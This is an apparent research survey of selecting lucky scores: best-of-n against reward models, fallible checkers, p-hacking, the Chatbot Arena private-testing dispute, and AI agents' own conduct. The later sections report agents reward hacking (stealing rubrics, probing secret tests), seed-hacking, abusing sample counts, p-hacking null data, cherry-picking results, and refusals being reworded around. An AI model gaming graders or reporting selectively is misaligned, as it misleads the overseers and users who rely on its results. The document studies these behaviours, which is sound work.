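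Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied when a peak appears, using a simplified mathematical model in which both the truth and the judge are linear functions. More candidates always help if the judge is close enough to the truth, but if it is far enough away, there is a best number of candidates, and exceeding it can increase the error. They saw a peak in practice when Llama-3-8B answered school mathematics problems and a weakly prompted Mistral-7B scored the answers. They made the judge deterministic, so its errors were fixed too.

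The best n also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

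√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. This rule fitted the results closely, explaining 97–99% of the variation. Extra selection pressure is useful only until K reaches about ln M. Since K is roughly ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the number of candidates worth drawing grows as a power of the amount of data. In their theory, that power is somewhere between a half and one. The gain itself grows very slowly, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 12%.

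Some of the experiments used noisy preference labels. That noise would average out if annotators compared the same pair many times. But once a developer has trained a reward model on the labels, their errors are part of the model, and an agent that queries it repeatedly will get the same errors each time.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Other remedies let n grow but try to avoid the candidates whose scores are most likely to be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. For each answer, they took either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method showed any overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, whereas a plain average of the five scores did overoptimize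 with those labels. Training with new seeds redraws part of the fixed error, which regrading with a single model can't do, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all five models share.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used only one reward model. They trained a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they treated its prediction error as a sign that the reward model's score was unreliable and subtracted a multiple of the error from the score. In one example, a long-winded wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by the reward model's score, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

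Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 candidate answers for each question from three benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
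| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. The other two benchmarks were harder tests because the second network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. On those benchmarks, the penalty made a bad grader less harmful, but the best method was still to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical-looking answer.

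*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures how typical an answer is by how often it appears. The method samples many solutions to a problem, groups them by final answer, discards the rare answers and picks the remaining one with the highest reward. The researchers reasoned that a reward model is likely to make its largest errors on answers the language model rarely produces, because it has seen few examples of them. They tested the method with Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics problems from AIME24, drawing between 100 and 2,000 solutions. At 2,000, they discarded any answer that appeared fewer than ten times. As the number of solutions grew, ordinary best-of-n tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady. From 200 solutions upward, it beat both best-of-n and a simple majority vote.

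That filter only works when answers can match exactly. Ten essays on the same subject will all be different, so counting them doesn't help. The filter also throws away correct answers to problems so hard that the model rarely solves them. Neither counting nor Yu's penalty can catch a mistake that appears often and that the reward model scores highly. These studies used different models and tests, so their results don't show which remedy is best. For a developer who can obtain some true scores, tuning n is the most direct remedy, because the developer can measure the decline instead of guessing which answers cause it.

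### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Many graders only pass or fail an answer, so an agent can keep generating answers until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this method is appealing because it could in principle continue until an answer is correct. The paper also notes that checkers such as unit tests and language-model judges sometimes pass wrong answers.

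Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time. The checker passes every correct answer, but it also gives a false pass to 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, there will be about 100 correct answers, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is

100 / (100 + 495) = 17%

An agent that stops at its first pass will therefore submit a wrong answer 83% of the time. More attempts make a pass more likely, and a hundred almost guarantee one, but the answer that passes still has only a 17% chance of being correct. With a perfect checker, a hundred attempts would produce a correct answer 63% of the time, and unlimited attempts always would.

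In this example, a correct answer is twenty times as likely to pass the checker as a wrong one, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 20. If the model is right half the time, 95% of accepted answers are right. If it is right one time in a thousand, only 2% are. Repeated sampling is most tempting on hard questions, where an accepted answer is least likely to be right. A better model that got this question right 30% of the time on its first attempt, with no checker, would beat the weaker model with unlimited attempts.

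Running the checker again on an accepted answer helps if its false passes are random each time, as with a flaky test. If a wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, requiring two passes cuts the false-pass rate to 0.25% and raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. But if the test suite lacks a case that would expose the mistake, the wrong answer will pass every rerun, and the agent needs a different test to catch it.

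## What do the statistics of p-hacking say about repeated tries?

Scientists face much the same problem as an agent with a fallible checker. When there is no real effect, the standard statistical test gives a false pass about one time in twenty, and a scientist who dislikes the result can often try again.

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) illustrates the test with someone who claims to make coins land tails by asking them to. This person asks 1,000 coins, flips each once and gets 527 tails. If asking has no effect, the chance of 527 or more tails is slightly under 5%. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is under 5%. When there is no effect, a significant result is a false positive, and the 5% threshold limits these to one test in twenty.

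The limit applies to a single test planned in advance. P-hacking means trying several tests, or several versions of one test, and reporting whichever comes out significant.

### Separate tests and repeated looks

If 20 people with no power over coins each try the trick, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same formula applies to regrading an essay, with 5% here in place of 2.3%. Statisticians call this rising chance of a false positive the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 people would need a p-value below 0.25%.

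A researcher can also get many chances from one experiment by testing the data as they come in and stopping once the result is significant, a form of optional stopping. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how often this produces a false positive. The table compares their rates for normally distributed data, tested after each equal-sized batch, to the rates for separate experiments.

| Number of tests | Separate experiments | Looks at one growing experiment |
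|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Repeated looks raise the false-positive rate less than the same number of separate experiments would, because the looks share data. Nine-tenths of the data at the tenth look were already there at the ninth, so the two tests usually agree. But even five looks nearly triple the false-positive rate.

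A researcher who keeps adding data and retesting is certain to get a false positive eventually if there is no limit on the data. Suppose the researcher tests after 100 observations, then 10,000, then a million, multiplying the data by 100 each time. The test measures how many standard deviations the total is from what chance predicts, and a result beyond ±1.96 is significant. At each retest, the old data are only 1% of the total, so if they were not significant before, they can shift the new result by at most 0.2. The result will therefore be significant whenever the new data are more than 2.17 standard deviations out, which happens 3% of the time. Even if every earlier test was negative, the next has at least a 3% chance of a false positive, so the chance of avoiding one through m tests is at most 0.97ᵐ, which shrinks toward zero as m grows. The wait could be impossibly long, though, because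 each test needs a hundred times as much data as the last.

Doctors running clinical trials have good reason to look at the data early because, as the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains, patients might otherwise keep receiving a treatment already shown to be inferior. A stricter threshold at each look keeps the repeated looks from raising the overall error rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a threshold of 1.07% keep that rate at 5%. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because each look includes the data from earlier looks. McPherson also stressed that the trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

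### Many analyses of the same data

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how much ordinary research choices can raise the error rate. In one experiment, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 4%. The song could not have caused this difference in age, even though the data were genuine and the statistical method was standard.

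They then simulated experiments with no effect, generating 15,000 samples for each scenario. The basic design had two groups of 20 people. The table shows how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test with 20 people per group, then add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
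| Ignore gender, adjust for it, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

If the four kinds of choice acted independently, they would together produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the choices combine. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons make 72 possible analyses of one experiment.

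Simmons and colleagues blamed p-hacking on a desire for significant results combined with real uncertainty about the right analysis, and didn't think most researchers who do it are dishonest. In about 30 articles, they found many different rules for discarding reaction times as "too fast", including dropping the fastest 2.5% and dropping anything under 300 milliseconds. No single rule was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could sincerely settle on the one that gave a significant result. They also cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results.

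To remedy this, Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers choose a stopping rule before they start and report it, along with every measure they collected and every condition they ran. They acknowledged that this would not stop deliberate deception.

### What carries over to grading

Regrading an unchanged essay is like running separate significance tests, provided that the noise is independent each time. However, a significance test has the same 5% error rate whenever there is no effect, while a grader's false-pass rate depends on the essay's quality. In the running example, that rate is 2.3% for the essay with a true score of 70 and 42% for one with a true score of 79, so no single correction works for both.

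Any correction also depends on the number of tries. To hold the weaker essay's overall chance of passing at 2.3%, the judge would have to raise the pass mark from 80 to about 84 for ten tries and 87.5 for a hundred. Running agents in parallel can hide the number of tries. If twenty agents each submit the essay five times, each agent's log shows only five tries, which would justify a pass mark of 83. But the essay has had a hundred tries in total, so the chance that at least one agent gets a pass at that mark is 37%. If only the successful agents report back, nobody reading their logs will see the problem.

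An agent that keeps a running average of its scores and stops when the average reaches the pass mark is doing the equivalent of repeated looks. The analogy partly fails, in the grader's favor, because the pass mark stays fixed, while a significance test requires a smaller and smaller average difference as the data grow. Even with unlimited gradings, the weaker essay's average has only a 2.4% chance of ever reaching 80, barely more than on one try. Repeated grading can still help borderline work, and the essay at 79 would eventually pass 75% of the time. The figures from Armitage and colleagues do apply to an agent that tests a new version of a program on more and more questions until it scores significantly better than the old one.

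For an agent, flexible analysis means choosing the judge, the scoring instructions, which questions to leave out or which runs to discard as broken. These choices can exploit bias as well as noise. An agent that could choose among Sunkavalli's twelve judges, for example, could gain far more by finding a lenient one than by resubmitting to a harsh one.

A sincere researcher can defend each choice as a reasonable way to analyze the data, though sincerity doesn't make a false result less likely. That defense is much weaker for submitting an identical file fifty times and reporting the best score.

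### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that a stopping rule should affect how we read the data. In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses a degree of belief, and evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Rouder compares fair coins with coins that land tails 52.5% of the time. Exactly 527 tails in 1,000 flips is 4.3 times as likely with the biased coins. Someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now favor an effect by 4.3 to 1, while someone who put the odds at a million to one against an effect should still put them at about 235,000 to one against.

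The stopping rule drops out of this calculation. For either hypothesis,

P(data and stopping now) = P(data) × P(stopping now, given the data)

The researcher looks at the data to decide when to stop, without knowing which hypothesis is true. The last term is therefore the same for both hypotheses and cancels in the Bayes factor. Rouder quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who called it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".

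Rouder tested this by simulating 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with a moderate one. Each stopped when the Bayesian odds reached 10 to 1 for or against an effect, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the proportion with a real effect matched those odds. This was still true when experiments stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 5%, although that rule raised the rate of false positives to 11.5%.

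Armitage accepted the mathematics, but said in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) that whereas Savage and others counted the irrelevance of stopping rules in favor of Bayesian methods, "my own feeling goes the other way". The guarantee also depends on the starting beliefs. In Rouder's main simulations, the effects came from the same distribution that the analysis assumed. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue that problems arise when researchers use default or convenient assumptions about the size of the effect, as they do in most practical applications.

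Even with perfect starting beliefs, the argument requires all the data, so it doesn't protect against selective reporting, in which someone chooses which results the reader sees. Suppose a judge receives equal numbers of essays with true qualities of 70 and 85, and an agent reports a score of 80 for one of them. If the agent had the essay graded once, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that it is the better essay. If 80 was the best of ten scores, the odds are almost 3 million to 1 that it is the weaker one, because ten gradings of the better essay would almost never all come out at 80 or below. A Bayesian who knows there were ten gradings can allow for this, but one who assumes there was only one will be fairly confident in the wrong conclusion.

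### The Chatbot Arena dispute

A dispute about hidden tries broke out in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. The noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000.

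*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies were testing many private versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best one's score. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 matchups in which they asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

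To measure the effect of luck, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In *Our response*, Arena's operators objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary statistical noise. They were right, but a company that can keep the higher score benefits from ordinary noise.

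The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain from many private tests. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points from ten. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the noise from 3,000 votes.

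The two sides gave fairly close estimates of the gain from luck alone. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. They used the √(2 ln k) approximation, which is too high, and the exact figure is 14.3. Arena's own simulation gave about 11.

Most of the disagreement was about versions whose true scores differ. Singh and colleagues gave an example in which true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and estimated a gain of about 56 points from 50 versions. The more exact calculation gives 47 points, and the formula for a winner's true gain implies that about 43 of them are real. Arena argued that this part of the gain is not a problem, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. On these assumptions, the winning version is much better than average, as judged by Arena's voters. But the ranking of companies can still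 be misleading. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several private versions while the other developer entered only one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether every company had this opportunity. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues said they had learned of the practice only when they asked Arena's operators why their own model appeared so rarely in matchups.

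Private testing can also help a company learn what Arena's voters like. Any resulting gain would come from fitting those preferences, not from luck. Singh and colleagues found that replacing 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but didn't improve its score on MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Arena replied that this doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge.

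Arena's main defense against luck was that models keep collecting votes after release. This works, but slowly if the earlier votes still count. If a model received 2,000 votes in private testing, 2,000 new votes would halve the lucky part of its score, and cutting that part to a tenth would take 18,000. Counting only the new votes would remove it at once.

New votes also don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the publicly available one. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. They also said they would add the public version and update their policies.

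In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena announced preliminary plans to state that all developers may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to do more, including publish every score permanently and strictly limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Readers could tell from Arena's label that the developer had tried many versions, but the scores of the losing versions could stay private.

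Private testing was already common when Arena was called LMArena. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Arena has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

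## Do AI agents chase lucky scores of their own accord?

There are few documented cases of an AI agent deliberately rerunning a noisy grader until it got a lucky score. Agents that cheat usually find a more reliable method. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys cases of reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to steal a grading rubric from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret test suite. OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. None of the surveyed cases involves rerunning the same grader in the hope of a better score.

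One likely reason is that resampling is a weak way to cheat. In the running example, an essay with a true quality of 60 has a 0.3% chance of passing within a hundred tries, while an agent with stolen answers would pass the first time. Resampling is also harder to recognize, because an agent that adjusts a setting and runs the test again may be doing ordinary research. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, reports that in preliminary experiments with open-ended tasks, agents could keep tweaking minor settings indefinitely, which made overt cheating less likely. If one of those tweaks improves the score by luck, the log looks the same as it would for a real improvement.

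Developers can at least look for graders that would reward resampling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search through the training runs of Beam, a coding model, for identical or very similar code changes that had received different grades. This check can find a noisy grader whether or not a model has learned to exploit it.

An agent counts as chasing luck only if it chose to try again itself, rather than following its user or a fixed rule. There should also be some sign that it knew the gain was noise. A lucky final score is not enough evidence on its own. The cases below meet these conditions to very different degrees.

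### The seed change in autoresearch

The best-known example comes from autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and measures its validation loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text held back from training. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts to the previous version. In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments.

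Karpathy published a plot of the edits the agent had kept. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed only the seed, not the training method. When people do this, researchers call it seed hacking, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) defines as selecting seeds that make a method look better than a baseline when it isn't.

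The new seed probably did lower that script's loss, and would have done so again if the agent had rerun the script on the same machine. But a lucky seed rarely helps after other changes to the script. When the agent tried seed 137 in a later session, starting from a different version of the script, the seed did not help.

The agent seems to have come up with the seed change by itself. Karpathy said in the thread that he had deliberately avoided much prompt engineering because he was curious what the agent would do by default. However, the loop kept the change because of a fixed rule, and the thread doesn't show why the agent tried it. A careful researcher might also run a second seed to measure the score's noise, and this loop would count that check as an "improvement" whenever the second seed happened to do better.

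Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, write that loops with a single score "are known to game the score by changing seeds", but they don't cite a case. Their own system, which designs navigation software for a four-legged robot, makes agents write down a prediction before each experiment and stops them from editing it afterwards. The agents rejected about three-quarters of their own hypotheses, so they are unlikely to have accepted every lucky result. Luck can still affect the results, because the system trains each design with one seed and adds two more only if the first result looks promising. If the final score is the average of all three runs, it still includes a third of the first run's luck.

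### The nanoGPT speedruns

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for autonomous research, has published the most direct report of agents exploiting noise. It gave agents the nanoGPT speedrun, a task in which they train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. In this version, agents can change the optimizer (the method for updating the model during training) and related settings, but not the model or the data.

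Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers two weeks in which the coding agents Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs. To prevent seed hacking, a result counted only if it beat the target by more than a noise margin. At least one agent understood the reason for this rule. According to a timeline of one Claude Code session, the agent judged a "reseed" of one recipe to be "a lottery". The recipe did not clear the margin, and the agent stopped working soon afterwards. Codex audited its own statistical claims, but it tended to stop training runs too early to judge them properly.

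In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a much larger experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted eight days. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reduced this to 2,726, compared with the human record of 2,600.

Prime Intellect tightened the rules for this experiment because models in earlier runs would "abuse the number of samples to pass the statistical test". It doesn't say how many times this happened or exactly what the agents did. They might have kept adding training runs until the average passed, or left out the bad ones. Either way, the agents themselves decided how many results to collect or report, so this is better evidence that agents chase lucky scores than the autoresearch case is. But it doesn't show whether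 they knew they were exploiting noise or believed they were running a fair test.

Under the new rule, an agent that wants to claim a record must run a script that trains its recipe once on each of eight seeds that the agent can't change. A checking program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859, slightly better than the 3.28 target. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand.

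That chance implies the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If a recipe's true average loss is exactly 3.28, it doesn't beat the target, but a single training run would still get below 3.27859 about 14% of the time. An agent that trained the recipe 26 times and submitted only the best eight runs would pass about half the time. Fixing the number of runs and their seeds prevents this.

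Rerunning an unchanged recipe on the same seeds gives nearly the same eight losses, so ordinary regrading gains very little. But if the agent can edit how the script uses its random numbers, for example by drawing one extra number at the start, it can get the effect of new seeds without touching the old ones. The one-in-a-thousand chance also applies to each claim separately. For 100 independent claims, all for recipes whose true average is exactly 3.28, the chance of at least one false record is

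1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

For 1,000 such claims, the chance of at least one false record is 63%. Recipes that are clearly worse than the target are much less likely to pass, so the risk depends on how many borderline claims the agents make. The claims are also not fully independent, because they all use the same eight seeds. This makes a false record less likely, but several could appear together if those seeds happen to suit one family of recipes.

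A separate language model audited every run hourly. Prime Intellect stopped using it after hundreds of its reports found no cheating. The stricter rule may partly explain the absence of cheating, though Prime Intellect expected the best models not to abuse the number of samples anyway.

Many of the agents took noise seriously. Their instructions included an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the loss changes slightly when the same recipe is trained again on the same seed, because the chips are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can detect smaller differences with the same compute by comparing two recipes on one seed. Stronger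 agents tested borderline recipes on three seeds and ran all eight only when a record seemed likely. Weaker ones abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad seed, an error that makes them miss good recipes but doesn't inflate their scores.

In these runs, the agents mostly used their measurements of the grader's noise to avoid fooling themselves. Measuring the noise doesn't prove that an agent is honest, though, since an agent trying for a lucky pass would need the same information to plan how many tries to make.

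The experimenters' own procedure also favored lucky runs. To save computing time, they usually started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model and agent software typically differed by about 54 steps. If that is the average gap and the results are normally distributed, the best of three runs would need about 40 fewer steps than the model's average run. The published 24-hour results for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are only 35 steps apart, so luck could account for the difference. The recipes passed the eight-seed test, so this selection affects the comparison of models more than the records.

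### Agents that p-hack

There is much more evidence that agents select lucky results when they analyze data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants. A random half joined the program, which had no effect on anyone. The agents could look at nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They could also choose which participants to include and what to adjust for. Their task was to produce one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

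A single test planned in advance would be significant 5% of the time. The next table shows how often the agents reported a significant result, and how many independent tests it would take to get at least one significant result that often.

| Agent | Reported a significant result | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
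| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

If the 18 outcome measures were independent, an agent that tested each one once and reported the best result would find a significant result about 60% of the time. Three of the four agents exceeded that rate, presumably by also trying different subgroups and adjustments. Tests on the same data aren't independent, so the agents may have tried more analyses than the table suggests.

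These agents never collected new data, so they were not strictly regrading. They chose among many reasonable analyses after seeing the results, as Simmons and colleagues described human researchers doing. Each analysis was sound on its own. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's code on new simulated data with no effect, it gave a significant result between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about as often as it should.

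Researchers can test an agent for this kind of selection by resetting it and giving it different data, which they can't do with a person. Gunsilius and colleagues first let the agent choose an analysis. They then drew many random subsamples, each containing a tenth of the participants, and ran the agent's code on each one. They sorted the subsamples by whether the chosen analysis looked at least as significant as it originally had. Finally, they restarted the agent on subsamples of both kinds and counted how often it chose the same analysis.

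GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis in 10.1% of the favorable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The two rates would be about the same if it had picked the analysis for reasons unrelated to the results. To correct for this, Gunsilius and colleagues multiply the reported p-value by the rate in favorable subsamples divided by the overall rate. With 640 restarts per analysis, this cut the share of false positives from 98% to 5.1%. The correction also causes the test to miss some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test with 240 restarts detected it 50% of the time.

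The agents were asked for something compelling, so this is not evidence that they p-hack entirely unprompted. But the request was fairly mild, and nobody told them to search until something was significant. The same prompt also had instructions to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

Their logs show that they can recognize the problem and still not avoid it. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analyzed survey data on immigration and support for welfare for a user who wanted to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then picked one outcome because it had "the clearest negative estimate". On resampled data, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked favorable as it was overall. Correcting for this selection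 raised the p-value from 1.2% to 3.0%, but the finding remained significant.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed more restraint on a different dataset, about minimum wages and jobs in fast-food restaurants. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it refused because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Restarting it on subsamples revealed no sign of selection. The agent sometimes recognized the data from a famous economics paper, but disguising the data hardly changed the result. In the employment simulation, however, the same model reported significant results 74% of the time even though there was no real effect, so an agent's behavior on one task does not reliably predict its behavior on another.

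On the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna chose analyses partly for their significance and partly because they seemed sensible. It was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure produced the most significant result. But it also favored one measure, which it chose 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. Two other AI models reviewed its analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, so checking whether an analysis is reasonable reveals little about whether the agent picked it for its result.

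*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found weaker effects from a more explicit instruction. Claude Code and Codex were told to choose, from the results of defensible approaches, the one that best matched a hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and Codex's rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. Both changes were within the margin of error. In some runs, the agent left its estimates unchanged but overstated its conclusion. In one of these, it replaced the test it had planned, whose result was not significant, with a looser rule based on counting results.

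In other cases, the user asks the agent to look for a favorable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyze A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Some people asked it whether any seven-day period had a significant result, or whether it could find a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. These requests occasionally succeeded. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues as showing that rewording such a request can get coding agents past their refusals to p-hack. Although the user starts the search in these cases, the agent makes each extra comparison take very little effort.

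Research agents can also report their results selectively. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, found a Claude Code agent cherry-picking results from model configurations that were incompatible with each other. This is one case, and it is closer to misreporting than to resampling.

Findings like these may soon be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played researchers with opinions for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant effects that fitted their assigned views. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. But GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials of a useless program, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another.

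### Agents that re-test too much

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that some models spend most of their budget re-testing promising results. If agents were generally drawn to lucky scores, they should be reluctant to do this, because a promising result usually scores worse the second time.

The Wellocate environment simulates a laboratory looking for a useful protein. There are 160,000 candidates, each with a true value that the agent never sees. The agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one on a new candidate or one it has already measured. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% fail and return nothing. At the end, the agent names one candidate and its score is that candidate's true value, so it gains nothing by reporting a lucky measurement.

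Karim and Keon tested five models on a computer-generated set of candidates, called the grid, and on data from real proteins with the names scrambled to prevent recall. They compared the models with simple fixed strategies. One of these, the guessing rule, re-tests its best candidate a set number of times each round and uses the remaining measurements on new candidates similar to it. The table shows the share of measurements spent on re-testing and the average true value of the final choice, for the grid and for a protein called GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

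| Model | Grid: re-testing | Grid: final choice | GB1: re-testing | GB1: final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the grid, every model did worse than the guessing rule, but for different reasons. Karim and Keon split each model's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it finally chose.

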